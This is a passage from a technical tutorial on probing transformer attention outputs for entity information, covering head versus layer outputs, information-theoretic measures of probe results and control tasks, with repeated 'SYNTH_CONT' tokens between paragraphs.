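| Attention output, name blocked | 30.2% |
| MLP output | 31.3% |

Blocking the name cuts the rate by more than half, so attention's contribution to the answer depends heavily on the name. The remaining 30.2% may include prompts whose wording alone makes the answer likely. Attention can also pick up information from the name through other tokens that received it in earlier layers, a form of leakage that Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

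The extraction rate works like a probe with fixed weights, so it can't learn the answers from labelled examples. It is also strict, since an attribute that a trained probe could read doesn't count unless its word ranks first. Applying the same conversion to the residual stream at the name gave the answer an average rank of about 1,000, whereas in the attention output it ranked first by definition. At least in these cases, attention did more than pass on the most prominent fact about the entity.

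### Heads that ignore the question

Geva and colleagues described how the final position uses the question to pick the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that individual heads are often less selective. They studied mainly Pythia 2.8B on a small, hand-written set of prompts. They measured how much each head's contribution raises the score of each possible answer, and divided this effect between the tokens the head reads from.

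Some heads, called subject heads, draw almost entirely on the name and extract the same attributes whatever the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads read from the words of the question and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the person. Mixed heads do both. The correct answer gets the highest score because several sources raise its score at once.

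A probe can therefore find an attribute at the answer position even if the prompt is about a different one. In the invented example, a subject head might supply Edda Marlow's occupation at the end of "Edda Marlow was born in". A relation head might be important for the answer and still be useless to a probe, because its output is nearly the same for all 4,000 people. Chughtai and colleagues report that relation heads may depend more on the person in larger models.

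These experiments are several years old, and the models were small even then. Later work supports the general picture. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found two important sites in all the language models it tested: the early layers at the entity's tokens and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. But Choe and colleagues' Qwen results show that the roles of attention and MLPs at the first site can differ.

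An attention output can also carry an attribute without identifying what the attribute belongs to. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. They then trained a second model to generate inputs that would produce nearly the same internal vector as a given input. For the attention output at the position before the answer, these inputs had the same count but different target letters, so the output carried the count but little information about which letter was counted. By contrast, a head in GPT-2 Small that copies a name did encode that name.

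### Layer

The best layer depends on the position. Boer and colleagues' probes combine all layers of the residual stream to predict whether an answer comes from the prompt or the model's weights. At the last token of the entity, the probe's weight peaked at layer 14 in Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and at layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. At the first generated token, the peaks were later, at layers 16, 19 and 21.

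Attention outputs need a finer search over layers than the residual stream does, because each output contains only what its own layer has moved. Neighbouring layers can therefore give very different scores.

The name-copying experiment by He and colleagues shows how uneven the pattern can be. They let the final position in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the layers. Success was high for windows around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 for the two smaller window sizes, and recovered towards the end. Blocking attention to the name in windows of eight layers caused failures in the same two regions, but few around layer 24. A researcher who read only a single layer around layer 24 could badly underestimate how much information about the entity reaches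 the answer through attention.

Early layers still contributed indirectly. In one variation, layers outside the window could also attend to the name's position, which now held an unrelated word. Copying generally succeeded more often, even though the unrelated word should have interfered with it. Some layers may therefore help later ones find the entity without carrying information about it, and a probe on their outputs would miss that contribution.

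*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* found that the residual stream generally gave the highest accuracy. MLP outputs were slightly ahead of attention outputs in Llama-3.1 8B and about level with them in two smaller models. Accuracy mostly peaked in the middle layers, but the confidence intervals were too wide to single out one layer. These results are only a rough guide for entities, because the labels are relations between words, such as synonymy. It is safer to score every layer on the development set and report the whole curve.

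### Head output or head contribution

Within a layer, the narrowest choice is between the output of one head, o, and its contribution to the residual stream, c = W o, where W is the head's slice of the output projection. In the invented model, W has 4,096 rows and 128 columns. (Some models offer a further option, a compressed vector from which they compute keys and values, and *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found that it kept 99 to 100% of the entity information.)

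Although c is 32 times as wide as o, it holds the same linear information if W has full column rank, meaning that its 128 columns are linearly independent. In that case, any linear function of one vector can be written as a linear function of the other.

1. Take any linear probe on the contribution, with scores U c + b. Since c = W o, these scores equal (U W) o + b, so a probe on the head output with weights U W makes the same predictions.
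2. Take any linear probe on the head output, with scores V o + b. With full column rank, W has a left inverse W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ, for which W⁺W is the identity. A probe on the contribution with weights V W⁺ therefore gives V W⁺ W o + b = V o + b.

The toy head from earlier is an example of this. Its outputs for the two people were (1, 0.4) and (−1, 0.4), and its contributions were (1, 0.4, 0.6) and (−1, 0.4, −1.4). The third number of each contribution is the first minus the second, so it adds no information.

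In practice, the two probes can still score differently. The occupation probe has 1,032 adjustable numbers on the head output and 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 32,776 on the contribution. Most researchers also use regularisation, which penalises large weights to stop the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Suppose W multiplies one number of the head output by 10 and another by 0.1. To give both numbers the same influence, a probe can use weights of 1 and 1 on the head output but needs 0.1 and 10 on the contribution. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, the two weights add 1 each to the penalty in the first case, and 0.01 and 100 in the second.

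A regularised probe on the contribution favours whatever the head writes strongly into the residual stream, which is closer to what later layers receive. The head output takes less space to store, and a probe on it is quicker to fit. Both vectors carry the same linear information, so a difference in score between them comes from the fitting.

### What summing the heads can hide

The layer attention output is the sum of the heads' outputs, so signals from different heads can cancel. Suppose that, in one direction of the residual stream, head A adds +1 for physicists and −1 for painters, while head B adds −1 for physicists and +1 for painters. A probe on either head separates the two occupations perfectly, but the sum is 0 for everyone, so a probe on that direction of the layer attention output does no better than chance.

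Partial cancellation also lowers accuracy. If head B adds only −0.9 for physicists and +0.9 for painters, the sum is +0.1 for physicists and −0.1 for painters. Suppose the other heads add unrelated variation to the same direction, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best cut-off then classifies only about 58% of people correctly.

Summing over heads doesn't always destroy information, however. In the invented model, a layer's head outputs together contain as many numbers as the residual stream. If the layer's output projection is invertible, a linear map can recover every head output from the layer attention output. Invertibility rules out two heads writing along exactly the same direction, as A and B do, but they can still write along nearly the same one. The signal then survives as a small difference, and a probe needs large weights and enough data to find it.

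Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, rely on the same linear relationship. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a vector down into a small number of active features. They trained theirs on the concatenated head outputs of a layer, before the projection, because they could then see which heads each feature comes from. They expected to find the same features after the projection. They kept the heads together to avoid missing features spread over several. This is a good compromise for entity probes as well, though a probe with 4,096 inputs needs more data or stronger regularisation than one with 128.

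### The part that comes from the entity's own tokens

Because a head output is a weighted sum over tokens, one can keep only the terms from the name. For a set of name tokens E, this part of the head contribution is

c_E(t) = W Σ_{j in E} a(t, j) v(j)

This removes anything the head copies directly from other words. In "The physicist Edda Marlow arrived in Geneva", it excludes what a later head reads at the token "physicist". But some of what the prompt says about her occupation can remain, since earlier layers may already have moved "physicist" into the vectors at "Edda" and "Marlow".

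The restriction can also remove too much. Chughtai and colleagues found signs that information about the subject spreads to the words of the question, and that mixed heads pick it up there. A probe that reads only the part of the attention output that comes from the name would miss this information. The result also depends on whether E includes the whole name or only its last token.

### A comparison on relations

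Popovič and Färber compared several of these vectors directly. Their labels are relations between two entities, such as "child" or "crosses" (for a bridge and a river), not the entities or their attributes, so the vectors could rank differently when the label is an occupation.

Popovič and Färber used FewRel, a collection of sentences with two marked entities. They took the 16 relations in its validation part, with 700 examples each, and tested four models trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. They gave each model a sentence with the two names blanked out and asked it to fill them in. One sentence describes a woman as the wife of the actor Jackie Shroff and mother of Tiger Shroff. For this example, the researchers read the vectors just before the first token of "Tiger", when the model had processed the whole sentence except for that name. The label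 was the relation "child".

Each test drew five relations at random, with five labelled examples of each, and trained a linear probe on these 25 examples. The probe then classified new examples of the same relations. They repeated this 500 times with each of five random seeds. They also ran versions with ten relations and with one example per relation. The table gives the range over the four models:

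| Vector | 5 relations, 5 examples each | 10 relations, 5 examples each | 5 relations, 1 example each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head contributions, kept separate | 90–91% | 81–85% | 38–43% |
| Full attention state, heads combined | 75–87% | 64–74% | 59–66% |
| First entity's last token only, heads separate | 65% | 53–54% | 28–29% |
| First entity's last token only, heads summed | 60% | 48–49% | 35–37% |
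| Guessing | 20% | 10% | 20% |

With five examples per relation, separate head contributions gave the best results, beating the full attention state by 4 to 7 points in the Llama models and by 15 points in Qwen3 4B. The part from the first entity's last token did much worse. This is unsurprising when the label is the relation, because the words that express it ("mother of") are elsewhere in the sentence, and restricting the vector to the name removes what the heads read from those words. The low score therefore doesn't show that the part from the name carries little information about the entity.

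The probe may also be recognising what kind of name comes next. In a harder test with all 16 relations, its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on Llama-3.1 8B ranged from 99% for "constellation" to 40% for "part of". The relations "mother", "child" and "spouse", whose answers are all people, scored between 41 and 48%. Popovič and Färber found that the probe was less precise for relations with many possible answers. A probe that detected only the kind of name coming next could identify "constellation" but could not tell "mother" from "spouse".

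#### Does feature selection explain part of the gain?

Popovič and Färber gave the probe only some of the numbers in each vector. For each relation, they ranked the numbers by how well each one alone separated the training examples of that relation from the others, and kept the best 3,000. They measured separation by average precision, which is 1 if all examples of the relation rank above the rest. They used only the training examples to select the numbers, so the selection did not leak information from the test examples.

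However, the pools they selected from differ greatly in size. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has the same dimensions as the invented model, the separate head contributions over all layers consist of 1,024 × 4,096 numbers, or about 4.2 million, while the layer attention outputs consist of 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000. The larger pool offers many more numbers to select from, and some of them may happen to separate the relations well on their own. It doesn't contain 32 times as much independent information, though, because the 4,096 numbers in each head contribution are all mixtures of the same 128.

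The fewer the training examples, the more the selection depends on luck. With five relations and one example of each, the right example has a one in five chance of ranking first on a meaningless number. About 840,000 of the 4.2 million numbers would therefore get a perfect score by chance, and the ranking can't separate these from useful ones. With five examples of each relation, the right five of 25 would rank highest on a meaningless number only once in 53,130 times, which gives about 79 perfect scores by chance. This rough calculation treats the numbers as independent, which they are not within a head, but it fits the finding that separate head contributions fell far behind the full attention state when there was one example of each relation.

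In the two rows for the first entity's last token, one vector is exactly the sum of the others. Separate heads scored about 5 points higher than their sum with five examples per relation, but 6 to 9 points lower with one. Summing can't add information, so the sum's advantage with one example must come from the selection or the fitting. Part of the separate heads' advantage with five examples could have the same cause.

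Popovič and Färber also varied the number of selected features. With 200 per relation, separate head contributions in the three Llama models scored 84 to 87% on five relations, about the same as the full attention state with 3,000. On ten relations, they scored 82 to 83%, compared with 70 to 74% for the full attention state. So the gain doesn't require 3,000 features, though the 200 were still selected from the larger pool.

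Some of the gain may reflect information that the sum really loses. This is most plausible for Qwen3 4B, where the heads of a layer output 4,096 numbers in total and the residual stream has only 2,560, so the projection can't be invertible. Qwen3 4B also has the largest gap, but one model isn't enough to establish the cause.

A direct test would multiply the layer attention outputs by random matrices until both forms have 4.2 million candidate numbers, then select 3,000 per relation as before. The random mixtures would add no information, so if accuracy rose towards 90%, the larger number of candidates would explain much of the gain. If accuracy stayed near the original score, keeping the heads separate would be the better explanation.

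## Fitting the probe and stating its score as an amount of information

After choosing a vector, the researcher fits a probe to it and scores the probe, usually by accuracy. Researchers can also state the result in bits of information, which allows comparisons between labels with different numbers of classes. But there are several ways to define the amount of information in a vector, and for the same vectors one definition can give the maximum while another gives zero.

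### The fitting procedure

For one head of the invented model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the people into training, development and test sets with an entity-disjoint split, so that all sentences about Edda Marlow go into the same set.
2. Standardise the vectors. For each of the 128 numbers, subtract the mean of the training people and divide by their standard deviation. Use the same means and standard deviations for the development and test people.
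3. Choose a family of probes, such as linear ones.
4. Fit one probe for each of several values of λ, the strength of regularisation, by minimising the average cross-entropy plus λ times the sum of squared weights.
5. Keep the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the development people. The choice of layer or head belongs here too.
6. Score that one probe on the test people, once.

Ye and colleagues similarly standardised the vectors, trained a separate linear probe for each layer, and used development data to pick the layer. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes with different settings for each estimate, kept the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and then measured its cross-entropy on the test set.

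Splitting the data by sentence or question instead of by person can raise the score considerably. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a data set with several questions about each scientist. With one type of probe, switching from a split by person to a random split raised the scores from 0.765 to 0.904 for a Llama model, from 0.681 to 0.867 for Mistral and from 0.713 to 0.863 for Qwen. Part of the rise may be due to the use of a single test set instead of cross-validation, which changed at the same time. With a different probing method, the scores rose by less than 0.03.

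A leaky split can also lower the score. The data in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) came in pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe that had learned the first gave the wrong answer for the second. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised accuracy at layer 8 from 24.4%, which is below chance, to 56%.

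Regularisation matters most when a probe can classify every training person correctly. Such a probe can always reduce its training cross-entropy by making its weights larger, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. It then often gives a wrong answer a high probability when tested on new people. The penalty on squared weights stops the weights from growing indefinitely.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

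Researchers often choose linear probes because they seem too simple to learn a task by themselves. Whether they are too simple depends on the ratio of features to training examples.

In the invented model, a layer attention output has 4,096 numbers, and there are 3,200 training people. Stack their vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with an extra column of ones for the probe's constants. If the rows are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are more columns than rows, then X has a right inverse X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, for which XX⁺ is the identity. For any table S of desired scores, with one row per person and one column per occupation, the weights X⁺S give

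X (X⁺S) = S

All heads together have 131,072 features, or 41 for each of the 3,200 people in the training set. With that many features, the researcher could assign the occupations at random, set the score of each person's assigned occupation to 10 and all the others to 0, and find a linear probe that labels everyone "correctly". A single head has only 128 features, so a linear probe on its output can fit random labels only for far fewer people.

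A probe can still have many weights when the rank of its weight matrix is restricted. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used linear probes with matrices of rank at most 512. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, a rank-512 probe has about 4.2 million adjustable weights, a quarter as many as the full matrix.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds how well a probe can memorise random yes/no labels. The amount by which training accuracy can exceed 50% shrinks with √(P/N), where P is the probe's capacity in bits and N is the number of examples. The bound is useful only if P is much smaller than N. A probe on a layer's attention output has 32,776 adjustable numbers for 3,200 people, so the bound does not rule out any training accuracy here.

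High training accuracy is therefore no evidence of information in the vectors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 two-layer neural network probes had the right answer among their top ten at least 95% of the time on training data. On test data, 426 of them did so less than 50% of the time.

A probe trained on too few examples can also miss information that is present. *Before the Choice* (2026) probed vectors of 5,376 numbers taken from a model as it dealt with small invented worlds. One control probe's score rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then to 0.752 as the number of training worlds grew from about 218 to 421 and then to 852. A low score for a wide vector may therefore mean only that the training set was too small.

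### From cross-entropy to bits

Let Z be the label and R the vector. The entropy H(Z), the same measure that Sakata and colleagues used for ambiguous mentions, is here the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vector. For eight equally frequent occupations it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector and the true probability p(z|r) of each occupation given that vector. The difference is the mutual information:

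I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R)

Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the probe supplies estimates q(z|r). Pimentel and colleagues use its cross-entropy to bound the mutual information. With E for the average over people,

H_q = E[−log₂ q(Z|R)]
= E[−log₂ p(Z|R)] + E[log₂ (p(Z|R) / q(Z|R))]
= H(Z|R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. So H_q is at least as large as H(Z|R), and

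I(Z;R) ≥ H(Z) − H_q

Suppose the invented probe with 60% accuracy has a cross-entropy of 1.2 bits on the test people. The vectors then carry at least 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 bits about occupation. Most software uses natural logarithms and would report this cross-entropy as 0.83. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The cross-entropy has to come from held-out people. On the training people, a probe with 4,096 features can bring it close to zero, which would wrongly suggest 3 bits of information. The estimate also has sampling error. If −log₂ q has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits across test people, its mean over 400 people has a standard error of 0.075 bits, and an approximate 95% interval for the 1.8-bit estimate runs from 1.65 to 1.95 bits.

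### Why accuracy does not convert into bits

Accuracy depends only on the probe's first choice, while cross-entropy depends on the probability it gave to the right answer. These three invented probes are all right for 60% of people:

| Probabilities the probe gives | Cross-entropy | H(Z) − H_q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to its first choice, the rest shared equally by the other seven | 2.09 bits | 0.91 bits |
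| 0.6 to its first choice and 0.4 to its second, one of which is always right | 0.97 bits | 2.03 bits |
| 0.99 to its first choice, the rest shared equally by the other seven | 3.79 bits | −0.79 bits |

The probe in the middle row has narrowed each person down to two occupations, which accuracy doesn't measure. The one in the bottom row is overconfident, and we can't learn anything about the vectors from its negative score, since mutual information can't be below zero. The researcher could use the people in the development set to lower its confidence from 0.99 to 0.6, which would turn it into the probe in the top row. With equally frequent labels, an accuracy of 60% thus guarantees at least 0.91 bits, but the true amount may be more than twice that.

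When some labels are more frequent than others, even a high accuracy may correspond to no information. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) probed word vectors for grammatical properties such as tense and number. For Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, the same as always guessing the most frequent value, and the estimated mutual information was roughly zero.

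### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues drew a radical conclusion from the bound. Their argument has four premises:

1. The aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the vectors and the label.
2. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one. Researchers should therefore use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is.
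3. Processing can't add information about the label. For any function f of a text S, I(Z; f(S)) ≤ I(Z; S). Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
4. A language model gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, so in principle one can work out the text from the vectors, and no information is lost.

The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the original text does. A perfect probe would tell us about language but not about the model. On this view, it also makes no sense to ask whether the vectors encode the label or the probe has learned the task, because a probe that learns the task has extracted that information.

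The fourth premise ignores rounding, but it is hard to deny for exact numbers, since two different sentences are very unlikely to produce identical vectors. The first premise is the weak point. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who prefer simple probes may care about how easy the information is to extract, and they urge the field to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

Their own experiments show why ease of extraction matters. They compared BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, because one can work out the word from BERT's vectors. Yet in Basque the best of 50 probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty for BERT and 0.29 for fastText, so the score still partly reflected how hard the information was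 to extract.

For entities, the argument leads to an absurd result. Each of the 4,000 people in the invented example has a unique name, and the name determines the occupation, so H(Z|name) = 0. Any vector that differs from name to name therefore carries the full 3 bits about occupation. This is true even for a head that gives the name an attention weight of 0.001, a model with random weights, or a model whose training text never mentioned Edda Marlow. A sufficiently powerful probe could reach 3 bits by recovering the name from the vector and looking up the occupation in a built-in encyclopaedia, but the knowledge of occupations would then come from the probe.

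*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematics. A problem with a unique solution already determines its answer, so the question is whether the model can compute it. Total information therefore can't measure what a model knows about an entity.

### What a test on new people measures

The linear probe in the invented example finds only 1.8 of the 3 bits because it can't look up the occupations it has to predict. It is trained on 3,200 people and tested on 400 others, so it can succeed only if a rule learned from some people's vectors also works for other people's. This would be the case if, for example, physicists lay on one side of a plane and painters on the other. With the fixed random vectors described earlier, the total information would still be 3 bits, but there would be no such rule to learn.

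Ravfogel and colleagues produced this contrast in small transformers. They invented 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, and assigned the facts at random, so a subject's identity gave no clue to its attributes. They trained the subject vectors in some models and froze them at random values in others. With wide enough vectors, both kinds of model memorised every fact. They then fitted linear probes to the subject vectors and tested them on held-out subjects. The probes were almost perfect for the learned vectors and at chance for the random ones. The models with random vectors stored the facts in the weights of later parts of the network.

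Ravfogel and colleagues also tested pretrained models on real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, using the hidden state at the last token of the name. On a standard set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, limited to those each model could recall, the probe ranked the right answer first for 53 to 55% of new subjects, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. For people, the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right answer always comes first) averaged 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 at the input. The hidden states therefore group people by their attributes more clearly after some processing, though the name's tokens already allow some prediction. The study didn't test attention outputs separately.

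### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced "all the information present" with the information that a stated family of predictors can extract. For a family V, they define

H_V(Z|R) = the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in V achieves using R
H_V(Z) = the lowest that any probe in V achieves without R
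I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R)

The measure equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear predictors of a numerical label, with errors of a fixed size, the measure equals the label's variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance explained.

Their main example is an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the code can use none of it. Decryption makes the information usable, so processing can increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information. This makes usable information a suitable measure for studying neural networks, whose layers may make a label easier to read without adding information about it that wasn't in the text.

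In the earlier example, where the label is "yes" when two numbers have the same sign, the total information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than ignore the vector and give both answers a probability of 0.5. Its cross-entropy is then 1 bit, so the usable information for linear probes is zero.

The invented head's 1.8 bits are an estimate of the usable information for linear probes on its 128 numbers. The estimate is probably a little low, since a probe fitted on 3,200 people won't be the best linear probe for everyone. Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error when one fits and scores on the same sample. The limit grows with the complexity of the probe family and shrinks with the sample size. It is too loose to help here, and a held-out test is more informative. With 3,200 people, 90% confidence and no probability below 0.001, the part of the limit that doesn't depend on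 the probe family already allows an error of 0.86 bits.

Restricting the probe to a named family doesn't prevent memorising if the population is small. If the 4,000 people were the whole population and each vector had 4,096 numbers, some linear probe would fit all of them, so the usable information would be 3 bits even for random vectors. The researcher therefore has to treat the 4,000 people as a sample from a larger population and score the probe on people it wasn't trained on.

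Usable information doesn't have to come from training either. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, generated inputs from two hidden numbers and passed them through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. When the researchers instead predicted each network's vectors from the hidden numbers, the numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the random network and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights.

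This result is less worrying for occupations than for the positions and shapes of objects in images, which Kutluozen and colleagues mainly studied. Their argument requires a label that varies smoothly with the input, and people with similar names don't generally have the same job. Where they do share a job, a random network may well make the pattern linearly readable.

### Description length

Usable information depends on how well the best probe in a family predicts, but not on how hard that probe is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes that difficulty in the score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she must send so that Bob can reconstruct the labels exactly.

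In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block uses a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. With blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. For the 3,200 training people, the invented costs might be:

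| Labels already sent | Next block | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 290 |
| 200 | 200 | 2.6 | 520 |
| 400 | 400 | 2.2 | 880 |
| 800 | 800 | 1.8 | 1,440 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1.5 | 2,400 |

The total is 5,830 bits, compared with 9,600 for sending every label uncompressed. Encoding every label at the final probe's 1.2 bits would take 3,840 bits. The other 1,990 bits come from encoding labels while the probe was still learning the rule. If the probe for another head reached 1.2 bits per label after training on only 400 people, its total would be lower, because that head's vectors show the pattern more clearly. For random vectors, no block would compress on average, and the total would be at least 9,600 bits.

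Their variational code includes the cost of the probe directly. Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels, and weights that need less precision cost less. The code length is

L = KL(β‖α) + the expected cost of the labels under β

where α is a distribution over weights that both sides agree on beforehand and β is the distribution after fitting. The method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need.

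Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an early language model, using parts of speech and a control task that gave each word a random tag. At the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The online code took 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. With the variational code, the probe for the real tags kept 33 and 49 neurons in its two hidden layers, and the probe for the random tags kept 214 and 137. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

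Many test words had also appeared in training, so a probe that had memorised their tags could still predict them correctly. An entity-disjoint split, where no entity appears in both training and test data, already prevents this. For entities, description length is therefore most useful for comparing vectors when probes reach similar accuracy on them but need different amounts of training data.

The code length also depends on the training method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that an online code has no explicit penalty for model size and measures what a particular learning algorithm achieves. Code lengths are comparable only when they come from the same people, blocks and fitting procedure.

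### Giving the probe the form of the model's next component

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing the choice of probe family, which can otherwise seem arbitrary, on the model. Under this proposal, a probe with the same architecture as a component is used to estimate how much information that component could extract from its input. This quantity is the usable information for that architecture.

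They applied the idea to attention heads and syntax. Their probe had query and key matrices like those of a single head, but trained from scratch, and it used the resulting attention weights to assign a probability to each possible syntax tree of a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits from BERT's best layer and 25.5 and 27.7 from two related models, but far fewer from an untrained model.

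With the weights of BERT's own heads instead, no head closely matched the syntax trees. The measure is thus an upper limit on what a component of this form uses, because it shows what a head could extract with suitable weights, and the model's heads have different ones.

The right form of probe for an attention output depends on which component uses that output next. After the last layer, the model applies a linear map and a softmax, so by this principle the probe should be linear. A later head's value matrix also acts linearly on the head's input, if we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore normalisation. In the invented model this matrix reduces 4,096 numbers to 128, which doesn't restrict a probe that computes only eight scores.

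The MLP in the same layer is not linear. If it has 16,384 neurons, four times the width of the residual stream, its first matrix alone has 67 million weights. A probe with this structure could easily memorise 3,200 people, so the researcher would need strong regularisation or many more people. The MLP also receives the sum of the attention output and the residual stream. A faithful probe would take that sum as input, so its score would include any information about the entity that was already in the residual stream.

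### The invented example under each measure

The table compares the invented head with one whose output is a fixed random vector for each person. The MLP-shaped probe reads the residual stream after attention has added its output, and the 2.1 bits for this probe are also invented. In the last column, this probe's input consists entirely of random vectors.

| Measure | Invented model | Random vector for each person |
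|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new people | 60% | About 12.5% |
| Total information | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Usable information, linear probe | About 1.8 bits | About 0 |
| Online code for 3,200 labels | 5,830 bits | At least 9,600 bits |
| Usable information, MLP-shaped probe | 2.1 bits | About 0 |

Total information is the only measure that doesn't separate the two. The other measures depend on the probe family and the number of people in the training set, so a result such as "1.8 bits" is incomplete unless it states both.

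Refitting the probe on smaller training sets shows whether the result depends heavily on the number of people in the training set. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but don't output, trained its probe on 2,000 questions that shared no facts with the test set. Training on 1,000 gave nearly the same performance. If the probe's cross-entropy in the invented example is still falling between 1,600 and 3,200 people, the vectors probably hold more than 1.8 bits of linearly usable information.

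## Control tasks: what the probe can learn by itself

A probe with enough adjustable weights can score well by memorising which label belongs to which input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. A control task keeps the vectors and the set of labels but assigns the labels at random, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Voita and Titov's probe predicted random tags at ELMo's input layer more accurately than it predicted real parts of speech. For entities, the test works only if the same people appear in both the training and test sets, and several recent studies have run it without meeting this condition.

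### A random label for each word

Hewitt and Liang built their main control task as follows.

1. Start from a real task, in this case labelling each word of a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.
2. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag. "Run" gets the same random tag whether the sentence uses it as a noun or as a verb.
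4. Fit a probe of the same design to the same vectors with the random tags, and score it on held-out text.
5. Subtract. The difference is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The language model can't have learned the random tags, because the researchers made them up. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag.

They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, with about 40,000 training sentences:

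| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, default settings | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, far fewer units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With default settings, the hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. The small gain on the real task may therefore come from a greater ability to memorise rather than from grammatical information that a linear probe misses.

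Only some forms of regularisation helped. Dropout, the usual method at the time, sets some of the probe's inputs to zero at random during training. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective but didn't help the probe with a hidden layer. Stopping training early also had little effect. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to a few dozen or fewer worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could also help, though the right penalty was hard to find.

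The less selective probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns that end in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe picked up "proper noun" and "looks plural" as separate features and combined them itself. If so, its errors are weak evidence of how ELMo represents these words.

### How selectivity reversed a ranking of layers

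Earlier studies had found that probes for parts of speech did better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added a version of ELMo in which the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The accuracies on random tags follow from the other two columns:

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
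| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

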